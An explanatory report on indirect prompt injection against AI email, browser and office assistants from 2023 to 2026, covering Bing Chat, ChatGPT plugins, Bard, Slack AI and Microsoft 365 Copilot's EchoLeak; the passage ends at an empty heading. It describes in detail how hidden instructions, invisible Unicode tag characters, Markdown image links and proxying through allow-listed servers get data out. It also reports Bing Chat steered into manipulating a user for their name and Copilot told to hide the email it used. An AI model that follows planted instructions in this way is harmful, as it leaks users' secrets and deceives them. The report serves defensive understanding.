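# Incidents in which hostile content made AI browser assistants, email copilots and summarisers leak secrets or take actions, 2023 to 2026

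## How text in an email or web page can take over an assistant

AI assistants in email programs, browsers and office software do much of their work by reading. When a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail or a long web page, the software fetches that material and passes it to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model then writes the answer. Strangers wrote much of this material, since anyone can send an email or put up a web page. If a stranger's email contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may carry it out, using whatever access the user has given the assistant.

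In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant reads for its user, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. A prompt is the text a model receives as input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. In the Edge browser's sidebar, Bing Chat could read the open page, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

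In the older, direct kind of prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing into the chat. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the indirect kind makes that person the victim. One poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

### One stream of text

An assistant can follow instructions in a web page because its model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it processes text. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email or page. Markers label each part with a role: "system" for the developer, "user" for the person and "tool" for material from outside. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. The model should follow requests marked "user" but use text marked "tool" only as information for its answer.

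But the markers are just more input, and nothing forces the model to respect them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older one. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database cannot execute the input. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it handles all text the same way, by predicting the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text that the model follows as an instruction to approve him for interview. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers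 fixed SQL injection.

That explains why the attack is possible, but not why some planted commands work and others fail. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the difference inside the models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the words were identical, the probe could only learn the marker's effect on that activity.

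The researchers then tested the probe on users' messages from 200 real conversations, relabelled as tool output. If the markers governed how the model represents text, the probe should have classed these messages as tool output. Across four models, it instead put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent and that of "tool" at no more than 20 percent. The paper calls this "role confusion" because, inside the model, text that sounds like a user's is almost indistinguishable from text that a user wrote.

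The next experiment linked this to data theft. An agent, meaning a model that can operate tools as well as write, was given a web page to summarise and had access to a file of secrets. Every page contained the same command to send the file out, framed in one of 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest "user" reading on the probe, and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest.

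Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and left larger ones to future work. In a separate test, a crude attack that hid a plain fake user command in a web page worked in at most 2 percent of attempts on every model but one. They attribute this to memorisation, meaning that training has taught the models to recognise familiar attacks, but new wording can still get past them. They cite earlier work in which human testers who kept adapting their attacks reached success rates near 100 percent against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. This supports the memorisation explanation reasonably well but doesn't prove it for the largest commercial models.

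### The lethal trifecta

Obeying a stranger's text is not enough for an assistant to leak data. It must also *be able to* reach private data and send it out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that can carry data off. Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Moving data from the victim's account to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

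An assistant that reads its user's mail and can show pictures from the internet in its answers has all three things an attacker needs: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. The mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds private messages and any stranger can write to it. Pictures supply the third, since loading one can send data to the server that hosts it. Connectors, which let an assistant read or act in other services such as Google Drive, add more of all three.

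An attacker can't steal data if any one of these parts is missing. If the assistant's account is empty, with no mail, files or memory of past chats, a planted instruction can spoil a summary, but there is nothing to steal. If the assistant can read only documents that the user wrote, the attacker has nowhere to put the instruction. If it can read the whole mailbox but has no way to send data out, the model may still follow the planted instruction and find a password, but only the user will see it in the chat window.

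Vendors mostly choose that last option, because people want an assistant that can read their private data and other people's messages. Willison had collected dozens of cases by June 2025 and found that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A year later, OpenAI applied the same idea in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that planted instructions can still get in and distort an answer. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison liked the design because its limits do not depend on an AI system's judgment. He also inferred that ChatGPT in its default settings lacks robust protection against a determined data thief.

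The weakness of this approach is that data can leave by many routes, such as an image load, a call to a web service or a link that the user clicks. Blocking one route does not make the model any less likely to follow planted instructions.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an assistant that can delete files or send messages can do damage even if no data gets out. David C relays a broader rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger does. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would also stop an assistant from adding the flight in an airline's email to the user's calendar, even at the user's request.

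### Where the text hides

Attackers don't have to hide their instructions, because people ask for summaries of text they don't plan to read. Hiding them still helps, and it is easy because the person and the model receive different versions of the same document. The person sees what the browser or mail program displays, while the model often gets text extracted from the underlying file, without the colours, sizes and layout.

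Readers can't see white text on a white background or text one pixel high, but the model still receives both intact. Willison records a demonstration of each from late 2025. Abi Raghuram put white text in a PDF to attack the agent in Notion, a note-taking service, and the security firm PromptArmor used one-pixel text on a web page to attack Antigravity, Google's programming tool.

Attackers can also hide text in HTML comments. HTML is the code behind web pages and most emails, and a comment is a note in that code that browsers do not display. If the software that extracts the text keeps the comments, the model receives them with the rest of the text.

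Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. A string of them appears as blank space or not at all, but the model can still decode it. Brodt and colleagues list this trick as ASCII smuggling.

Attackers can also put instructions in metadata, the text that describes or accompanies a document, such as a page's title, an email's subject line and technical headers, or the address behind a link. People rarely inspect this text, and developers can easily forget that a stranger wrote it. A parameter-to-prompt injection needs only a link address. The link opens the real assistant, and its address contains the attacker's instructions, which the assistant runs when the victim opens the link.

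Images can hold instructions too, as Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023, and so can code that a programmer imports from a public repository. An attacker who controls the web server can show the hostile version of a page to AI systems alone. Ayush Paul did this to Anthropic's assistant Claude in a 2026 demonstration that Willison describes. The server sent the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's page-fetching tool, so a suspicious person who opened the same page would have found nothing wrong.

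### A stolen code, step by step

In an invented example, Maria's inbox holds a message from her bank with the login code 482913. The attacker knows only her email address.

1. The attacker sends Maria what looks like a shop's newsletter. Beneath the offers, in white type, a paragraph directs the reader to find the latest login code in the mailbox and attach it to the address of a picture.
2. Maria, who has not opened the newsletter, asks her assistant to summarise today's mail.
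3. The assistant's software fetches both messages and places them in the model's input, together with her request.
4. The model treats the white paragraph as part of its task. It writes an ordinary summary and ends with a line of Markdown, a simple notation that chat programs convert into formatted text. The line calls for a picture named `logo.png?c=482913` on the attacker's server.
5. The chat window displays the answer. To show the picture, Maria's browser must request it from the server, and the request includes the picture's full name.
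6. The server sends back a transparent dot and logs the request. The attacker reads 482913 in the log.

This is an image-link leak: the assistant writes a secret into an image's web address, so that loading the image sends the secret to the attacker's server. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls it Markdown exfiltration and counts it among the common forms of the attack. (A real thief would have to hurry, since login codes expire. The contents of a contract do not.)

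Maria's case is also a zero-click attack, which means the victim does not have to do anything except use the assistant as usual. If the attack had required her to open a link, it would have been a one-click attack.

Several defences could have protected her at different points. One is an injection classifier, a model that screens incoming content for planted instructions at step 3. If it flags the newsletter, the main model never receives the white paragraph. Microsoft, which calls the attack XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), sells such a detector as Prompt Shields. But a classifier only estimates whether text is an attack, and the attacker chooses the wording. Willison notes that vendors like to claim they catch 95 percent of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. At that rate one malicious newsletter in twenty gets through, and it costs the attacker nothing to send more.

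A Content Security Policy (CSP), which works at step 5, is a web page's list of the servers from which the browser may load images and other resources. If the attacker's server is not on the list, the browser refuses to send the request. The code still appears in the answer on Maria's screen, but it does not reach the attacker's server. The wording of the email cannot change this, because the browser decides by comparing server names.

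An assistant can still leak data if its list of permitted image servers is out of date. Salesforce, which makes software for sales departments, had let a web domain expire without removing it from its content security policy (CSP), which lists the servers its pages may load images from. According to Willison, Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security registered the domain in 2025 and showed that Salesforce's assistant would send customer data to it. Such a list also doesn't stop data from leaking through a link the user clicks, or through a tool on the vendor's own machines that fetches a web address for the assistant.

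It would help if the program asked Maria for confirmation between steps 4 and 5, before contacting an unknown server. But programs do not normally ask permission to show a picture, so it would probably not ask her in this version of the attack. It would be more likely to ask if the white paragraph had told the assistant to email the code to someone. Microsoft's guidance for developers describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defence.

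Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with its programming assistant, Claude Code, and swapped one routine permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, Willison reported in August 2026. Anthropic published the figure to promote an automatic check that would have blocked 89 percent of those commands, so it had a stake in the comparison. It also commissioned an outside firm to attack recent Claude models running with that check, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he considers the problem solved. That seems right, because the test covered 72 scenarios and a real attacker could try others.

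Each of these measures can fail, so vendors combine them. Microsoft (2025) says its products mark untrusted text, try to detect attacks, ask for user consent, and block known ways of leaking data. It calls this blocking deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules that give the same result every time.

### Reports, repairs and grades of evidence

Researchers who find such a path in a real product usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The flaw may get a public identifier, called a CVE, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

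trackr.live's *Watch the Image Fetch* reports a severity score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much it would expose, not whether anyone was harmed. Microsoft reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

Vendors make most repairs on their own servers, where the assistant runs, so every customer gets the new version quickly and without installing anything. But outsiders can't compare the old and new versions, which makes the repair hard to judge. Researchers have to repeat the attack, and if it fails, they may not know whether the vendor removed the cause or only blocked that one attempt.

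Evidence about these attacks falls into three grades. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works on a real product, usually against accounts they control. In an observed attack, someone has seen attackers using the method. Confirmed harm means that the attack is known to have hurt someone. Most published cases are demonstrations. A good demonstration establishes that the attack was possible on the day of the test. It doesn't establish whether a criminal ever tried the attack, or how often it succeeds, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

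Counts that mix the grades can mislead. Brodt and colleagues analyse thirty-six cases, which are useful for studying how attacks have grown more elaborate, but they include both academic studies and real-world incidents, so thirty-six is not the number of victims. A vendor's statement that it has found no sign of abuse is also limited by what its logs record, and a request for a small picture looks like any other web traffic.

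### Leaks with no attacker

Assistants can also expose information without anyone planting hostile text. Early in 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat began summarising emails labelled confidential, although administrators had set a data loss prevention policy (a rule that keeps marked material away from certain uses) to prevent this. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, and when the site's author tested Copilot with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny", its reply confirmed that the email existed but withheld the contents.

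A control had failed, which is serious for administrators, but no outsider had supplied instructions and the emails were in the users' own folders. According to TahawulTech, England's National Health Service, whose support site carried the notice, told BBC News that the emails' contents stayed with the people who had written them and that the fault had exposed no patient information.

A more common kind of leak occurs when Copilot is working as designed. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but in many companies that is far more than anyone intended, because of old group memberships and sites shared with all staff. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft counts such oversharing among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury, whose firm Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents,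 told John he had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Overly broad permissions exposed less when finding a layoff plan meant searching thousands of folders by hand, which few people would do, but an assistant can search them in seconds.

The remedy here is to clean up permissions, which injection classifiers and CSP don't do. But overly broad permissions also increase the harm an injection can do. An instruction planted in a stranger's email works with the victim's access, so it can be used to request any file the employee was given access to by mistake.

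## The first leaks from chat assistants, 2023 and 2024

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and within weeks researchers were steering it with text on a web page. Greshake and colleagues put their instructions in HTML comments on pages they opened in Edge on their own computers, so the public never came across them. On 1 March, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* relayed their summary, which described a chatbot silently turned into a "Social Engineer" (someone who gets secrets by manipulating people) that looks for personal information.

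In one test, the hidden instructions told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name. The researchers were thinking of a government trying to identify a journalist. One of them, playing the victim, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for tomorrow and their work. When the user mentioned journalism, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website, with the letters of the name scrambled in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker's site.

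The instructions only told the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model made up the small talk. In a test with a fake Amazon gift card, it added on its own that the offer would soon expire.

Microsoft already had a filter against hostile prompts, but it seems not to have covered web pages. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model drop its safety rules), but followed such a prompt when the researchers put it in a web page.

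The paper shows individual Bing Chat sessions but gives no success rates. Some of its most alarming results, such as an email that makes an assistant forward the attack to everyone in the address book, came from mock applications that the team built and filled with prepared content. The Bing Chat tests established that a web page could take over a real product, but stealing anything still required a trusting user, a limit that attackers soon found a way around.

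### Images as the way out

On 14 April 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described an image-link leak that Roman Samoilenko had found in ChatGPT. The image was a single pixel, too small to notice. The attack depended on the victim copying text from the attacker's website and pasting it into ChatGPT. The site added instructions to whatever the visitor copied.

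Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported a version of the attack that required no pasting to Microsoft on 8 April. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that the hostile text could sit in a reader's comment or an advertisement on a legitimate page. When the user opened the page and started chatting in the Edge sidebar, Bing Chat read the instructions. It behaved normally for two more turns, then wrote an image address containing a short summary of the page and the chat, along with any passwords on the page. The browser sent this data to the attacker when it loaded the image.

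This attack could reach only the open page and the conversation, since Bing Chat had no access to a mailbox. The attack is still a problem if the page shows private information and strangers can post comments on it.

Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. His old attacks failed, and he found that a new content security policy allowed images from only four Bing addresses. He couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else. The fix seems to have held. When he attacked Microsoft's Copilot in early 2024, he treated the image route as closed and looked for another.

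OpenAI had known about the same leak in ChatGPT since early April 2023 but took much longer to act. Anthropic fixed it in Claude, while OpenAI replied that it "won't fix" the issue, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. OpenAI's first countermeasure appeared that December. Rehberger noticed it one day after demonstrating the leak live on a consenting volunteer.

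Before showing an image, the ChatGPT web page now sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not use a fixed list of permitted servers. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the change but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked external images.

Rehberger tested OpenAI's check on image addresses with 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and it approved nine. Nobody outside OpenAI knew why it approved the address for "a" and rejected the one for "d". He got the word "hi" out by having ChatGPT load one approved image per letter. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* acknowledges that this was slow and easy to notice, but the iPhone app didn't have the check at all, so the original attack still worked there. In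 December 2024 the security firm Tenable told OpenAI about another way past the check, which OpenAI had not yet fixed when Tenable (2025) published its advisory.

### Plugins reach the mailbox

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI began letting other companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins. When Rehberger asked ChatGPT to open a web page, it followed instructions in the page's text and started a flight search he hadn't asked for, using the plugin of Expedia, a travel company. The search was harmless, so he looked for a plugin with access to something worth stealing.

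Zapier's ChatGPT plugin could read a user's email and files, and the WebPilot plugin could fetch web pages. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack that combined them. The victim asks ChatGPT to read a page, and WebPilot fetches it. Instructions in the page make ChatGPT get the latest email through Zapier, summarise it in 20 words and add the summary to a web address. ChatGPT then uses WebPilot to open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker's server.

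The plugin itself made the request, so the victim did not have to click anything and there was no image to block. On 19 May 2023, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called the attack the first working demonstration he had seen of plugins being used to steal private data.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, which is a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate authority. The attacker had no access to the victim's mail, but ChatGPT could reach it through Zapier's plugin.

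Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. The login matters because the planted text could have made ChatGPT open an ordinary confirmation link in the chat too.

This fixed one plugin. Rehberger then demonstrated an attack through Chat With Code, a plugin for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* showed that a hostile web page could steal a user's private code and make all of the user's private repositories public. OpenAI eventually required plugins to get the user's confirmation before acting, but Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* found that OpenAI enforced the rule inconsistently. Rehberger had argued for a stricter rule that would stop one plugin from triggering another by default. That would have covered Zapier, Chat With Code and later plugins, but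 it would also have made plugins less convenient to combine.

### Bard and the Google-hosted script

In September 2023 Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Rehberger built a working attack almost immediately, with help from Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison called it the first reported prompt injection to exploit this access.

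The instructions were in a Google Doc. Anyone can share a Google Doc without the recipient's permission, so an attacker could place one among a stranger's files and wait for Bard to read it. Bard then wrote the opening words of the user's conversation into an image address. In the demonstration, this exposed 20 words of chat history but no email or documents.

Extracting those words was harder than with Bing Chat because Bard already had a content security policy, which allowed images only from a few sources, including every address ending in google.com or googleusercontent.com. That looks safe assuming only Google controls what runs at google.com.

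But Google's Apps Script service lets any account holder write a small program, which Google hosts at an address on script.google.com. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a script that copied any data added to its address into a Google Doc belonging to Rehberger. He found a setting that let the script accept requests from anyone, then used the script's address for the image. The victim's browser sent the request because the CSP allowed google.com.

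Rehberger reported the leak on 19 September. When he asked about it a month later, Google confirmed that the leak had been fixed. The CSP had not changed, though, and Bard could still show images. He guessed that Google had begun filtering out image addresses with data inserted into them, but Google didn't explain the fix.

Companies repeated the mistake of trusting domains where strangers can run programs or collect data. Google made links in Colab, its service for running code in a browser, open a confirmation page first, but exempted links to its own domains. Embrace The Red showed that attackers could use Apps Script to get data out there too. As late as January 2026, researchers extracted the contents of dozens of messages from Superhuman AI, an email assistant, because its content security policy (CSP) allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is hosted on that domain and stores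 what people submit to it. Willison credited Superhuman with treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix.

### Slack AI puts a private key in a link

Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce. Each company's workspace is divided into public channels, which are open to every member, and private ones. In 2024 Slack's assistant, Slack AI, answered questions by searching the messages that the person asking had permission to read, including those in public channels the person had never joined.

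PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how an attacker could use this to steal an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another.

1. A developer saves an API key in a private channel that nobody else belongs to.
2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and posts one message. It contains instructions for answering anyone who asks for that key: display a loading error, followed by a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's server, and its address contains a placeholder word that the assistant is to replace with the key.
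3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds the private message and the attacker's message, because both mention the key, and puts them in the model's input together.
4. Slack AI displays the error and the link. The address behind the link now contains the real key.
5. The developer clicks to log in again, and the attacker reads the key in the server's log.

The attacker never sees the private channel and doesn't know the key. Slack AI replaces the placeholder with the key, using the developer's own access.

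The theft would have been hard to trace. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message it drew on, but in the demonstration it cited only the developer's own. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, a request for a manager's messages produced a fake login link, and this time Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were largely a matter of chance.

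SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* stressed that the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace and that the victim had to click a link. The first requirement limits the attack to dishonest employees and people who have taken over an employee's account. PromptArmor worried that an account might no longer be necessary, because Slack AI also began reading uploaded files on 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw. An outsider might then only have to get an employee to upload a PDF with hidden instructions. PromptArmor considered this highly likely to work but had finished its tests before the change. Salesforce did not answer when SC Media asked about it.

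Slack asked for more information on 15 August and received additional videos and screenshots. On 19 August it replied that the evidence was insufficient. Slack explained that every member of a workspace can search its public channels and said, "This is intended behavior." That was true of the public channel but didn't address the problem, because the key was in the private one. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, found the attack "a little hard to follow", which may partly explain Slack's response.

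PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August so that administrators could switch off the affected settings. It had given Slack six days' notice, which is short for a vendor, and it had a commercial interest in attention because it sells monitoring of other companies' AI products. But Slack deployed a patch on the day of publication. In its statement of 21 August, Slack (2024) wrote that the attack worked only under "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data.

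Slack did not describe the patch or directly confirm to SC Media that it addressed PromptArmor's attack. However, its statement referred to a researcher's blog post of 20 August, the day PromptArmor published.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the invisible code

Rehberger began working on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2024, and his work became public that August. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it can search an employee's email and documents. Rehberger could no longer use images to get data out, so he needed a method that Microsoft hadn't blocked.

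Rehberger's attack starts with a hostile email, though a shared document would also work. When the user asks Copilot about the email, the planted instructions make Copilot search for other messages. In one demonstration, it searched for Slack sign-in codes, which are sent as a second check after the password. The user had not asked for this search, and Copilot did not ask permission to run it. Rehberger expected Copilot to follow instructions in an email, but he was surprised that they could make it run a new search, since this meant that one email could bring any other message in the mailbox into the conversation.

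Copilot then wrote a link to Rehberger's server that contained the stolen text. Unlike an image, a link sends nothing until the user clicks it. The user might notice a sign-in code at the end of the address, so Rehberger made that part invisible.

Unicode's invisible characters include a little-used set of "tag" characters that match the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks one for one. Here is the word "hello" in both forms, with each character's Unicode number:

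| Letter | Ordinary character | Invisible tag character |
|---|---|---|
| h | U+0068 | U+E0068 |
| e | U+0065 | U+E0065 |
| l | U+006C | U+E006C |
| l | U+006C | U+E006C |
| o | U+006F | U+E006F |

Putting an E in front of a letter's four-digit number hides the letter, and removing the E recovers it. If someone adds the five characters in the right-hand column to `https://example.com/`, the address still looks 20 characters long but contains 25. When the user clicks the link, the browser sends all 25, and the server's owner converts the last five back and reads "hello".

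Anyone who examines the address with the right tool can decode the hidden text, which only has to escape the notice of a person glancing at the link. The technique is called ASCII smuggling after the old standard that covers those ordinary characters. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* reports that the researcher taught Copilot the conversion by including one worked example in the hostile email, the sentence "hello, today is a good day" in invisible form. Copilot could then encode sales figures and sign-in codes the same way.

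The attack required one click from the user, unlike EchoLeak a year later, which required none. A stolen sign-in code is also of little use without the password, so the leaked sales figures are more worrying.

Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January, and Microsoft closed the case the next day as low severity. He objected that they would matter as part of a longer attack but got no response. On 10 February he submitted the complete attack, which stole sales data, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case. In March he extended the attack to sign-in codes. He planned to present the work at a conference in April but held back when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. By early July his attack no longer worked, and he presented it on 24 August with Microsoft's agreement.

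The harm in both attacks came from combining parts that each looked minor or intended. Microsoft was right that an invisible character does no damage by itself, but it was judging only one part of the attack. Slack did the same when it defended the search of public channels.

Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop producing invisible characters, stop displaying clickable links and stop running searches without the user's involvement. He saw that links no longer appeared, but he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had done anything about the automatic searches. He asked for details of the fix so that other companies could learn from it, but got no answer.

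At the DEF CON security conference that August, another researcher, Michael Bargury, showed Copilot leaking data after a user asked it to summarise an email with hidden text. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes the demonstration.

### What vendors thought would be enough

Few vendors explained their reasoning in these two years, but their fixes make it fairly clear that most saw the leak as a problem with what the chat window displayed. On that view, if the window stopped loading images from unknown servers, nothing would get out, whatever the model wrote.

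Companies responded by blocking images. GitHub did this in June 2024, after Rehberger found the leak in its programming assistant, Copilot Chat. Willison listed five products that had the same flaw earlier: ChatGPT, Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM. The fix was well known by then, but companies kept releasing assistants without it.

In January 2024 Amazon fixed a leak in Amazon Q, its assistant for businesses, by preventing it from displaying any links. Willison noted that Microsoft 365 Chat apparently did the same. If so, the measure had gaps, because Rehberger's attack the following month depended on a link that Copilot displayed. Removing every link also makes an assistant much less useful for finding things.

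Filtering links by destination gives up less, but a list of trusted sites has a weakness besides the one Rehberger found in Bard. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a link can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as a reason for not relying on such lists. OpenAI's newer rule lets ChatGPT automatically open only exact addresses that a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found on the public web. An address containing Maria's login code would fail that test, whoever owned the server.

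Brodt and colleagues describe a common assumption that prompt injection is a version of SQL injection which sufficiently accurate classifiers would solve. They think this underestimates attacks that proceed in several steps. In *37C3 New Important Instructions*, his slides for a talk at a hackers' congress in Hamburg at the end of 2023, Rehberger listed content filters, a second model to check the first, and CSP among the available defences, but wrote that there was no deterministic solution and might never be one. The 2024 repair to Copilot supported his view, because it stopped his links from working but Copilot could still be manipulated by instructions in an email.

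## Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025: EchoLeak and its repair

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Unlike Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot, it did not require the victim to click a link. An outsider sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, Copilot's answer leaks company data to the outsider's server.

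EchoLeak was a demonstration, and the main account of it comes from the research group that found it, then called Aim Labs. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by Itay Ravia, who heads the group, describes a chain of steps, most of which bypassed one of Microsoft's safeguards. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later academic case study, relies on Aim's findings and adds no tests.

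### An email written for a human reader

Only an organisation's own employees can type questions into its Copilot. Before answering, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). So anyone who can email the employee, including an outsider, can put text where Copilot may fetch it.

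Microsoft screened this text with an injection classifier. Aim's researchers got past it by wording their instructions as a request to the email's recipient and never mentioning Copilot, AI or assistants. Office workers constantly ask each other to gather information and put it somewhere, so a classifier that blocked every such request would block a lot of legitimate email. Ravia also blames a shortage of good examples of real attacks to train classifiers on. Copilot's model treated the request as its own task.

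Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something unrelated. Aim didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so its researchers reasoned from the usual design, in which software splits long documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding acts as a position in space, and passages on similar subjects lie close together. The software converts the user's question the same way and fetches the nearest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

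An email about one subject has one position, so only a few questions will bring it up. Aim wanted to cover many positions at once, which Ravia calls RAG spraying. The researchers first thought of repeating the instructions with random changes, such as "@" for "a", which a language model can still understand. When they tested this on an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't predict the positions of the altered copies.

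They settled on a simpler method and wrote one very long email divided into sections. Each section had a heading on a subject that employees ask about, such as leave of absence or onboarding new staff, followed by the same instructions.

Suppose Tom, who works in finance, asks Copilot how to apply for parental leave. The email's section on leave of absence is close to his question, so Copilot retrieves it along with the company's real policy. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

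### Getting the data past three barriers

The instructions made Copilot pick the most sensitive item in its input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. The input included Tom's earlier conversation with Copilot and any documents it had fetched for him. If he had asked about an unannounced merger, the attacker could get the details. The attacker couldn't get files that Copilot hadn't fetched, at least in the attack as Ravia describes it. Rehberger's earlier attack went further by making Copilot search for new material.

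Copilot removed outside links from its answers before the user could see them. But Markdown has more than one way of writing a link. The usual form puts the address directly after the words to click. The reference form puts a label there and gives the address on a separate line. Here are both, with a harmless address:

```
[staff handbook](https://example.com/handbook)

[staff handbook][1]
[1]: https://example.com/handbook
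```

Both forms show the reader the same clickable words. Microsoft's filter caught only the first, so the second gave the researchers a working one-click attack.

They used an image to remove the need for a click. In Markdown, an exclamation mark in front of a link turns it into an image, and the filter missed reference-style images too. Tom's browser would now try to load the image automatically. However, the content security policy (CSP) of Copilot's page allowed images only from about thirty servers and domains, most of them Microsoft's, and the attacker's server was not among them.

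The researchers therefore looked for a server on the list that would pass the request on. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found an address in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, that fetched content from any other address and needed no invitation.

In the finished attack, the image's address began with the Teams server and ended with the attacker's server and the secret. Tom's browser contacted Teams, which the CSP allowed. Teams then contacted the attacker's server, and the attacker read the secret in the log. The CSP worked correctly, but it controls only which server the browser contacts, not what that server does next. Bard's CSP had failed for a similar reason in 2023.

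The attack worked because the Teams server made the second request itself, instead of redirecting the browser to a different address. Ravia says a redirect would have failed because the browser was expecting an image. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the Teams address an open redirect, which isn't quite right.

The email also told its "recipient" never to mention the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer's references. Reddy and Gujral point out that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

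### Is "LLM scope violation" a new kind of flaw?

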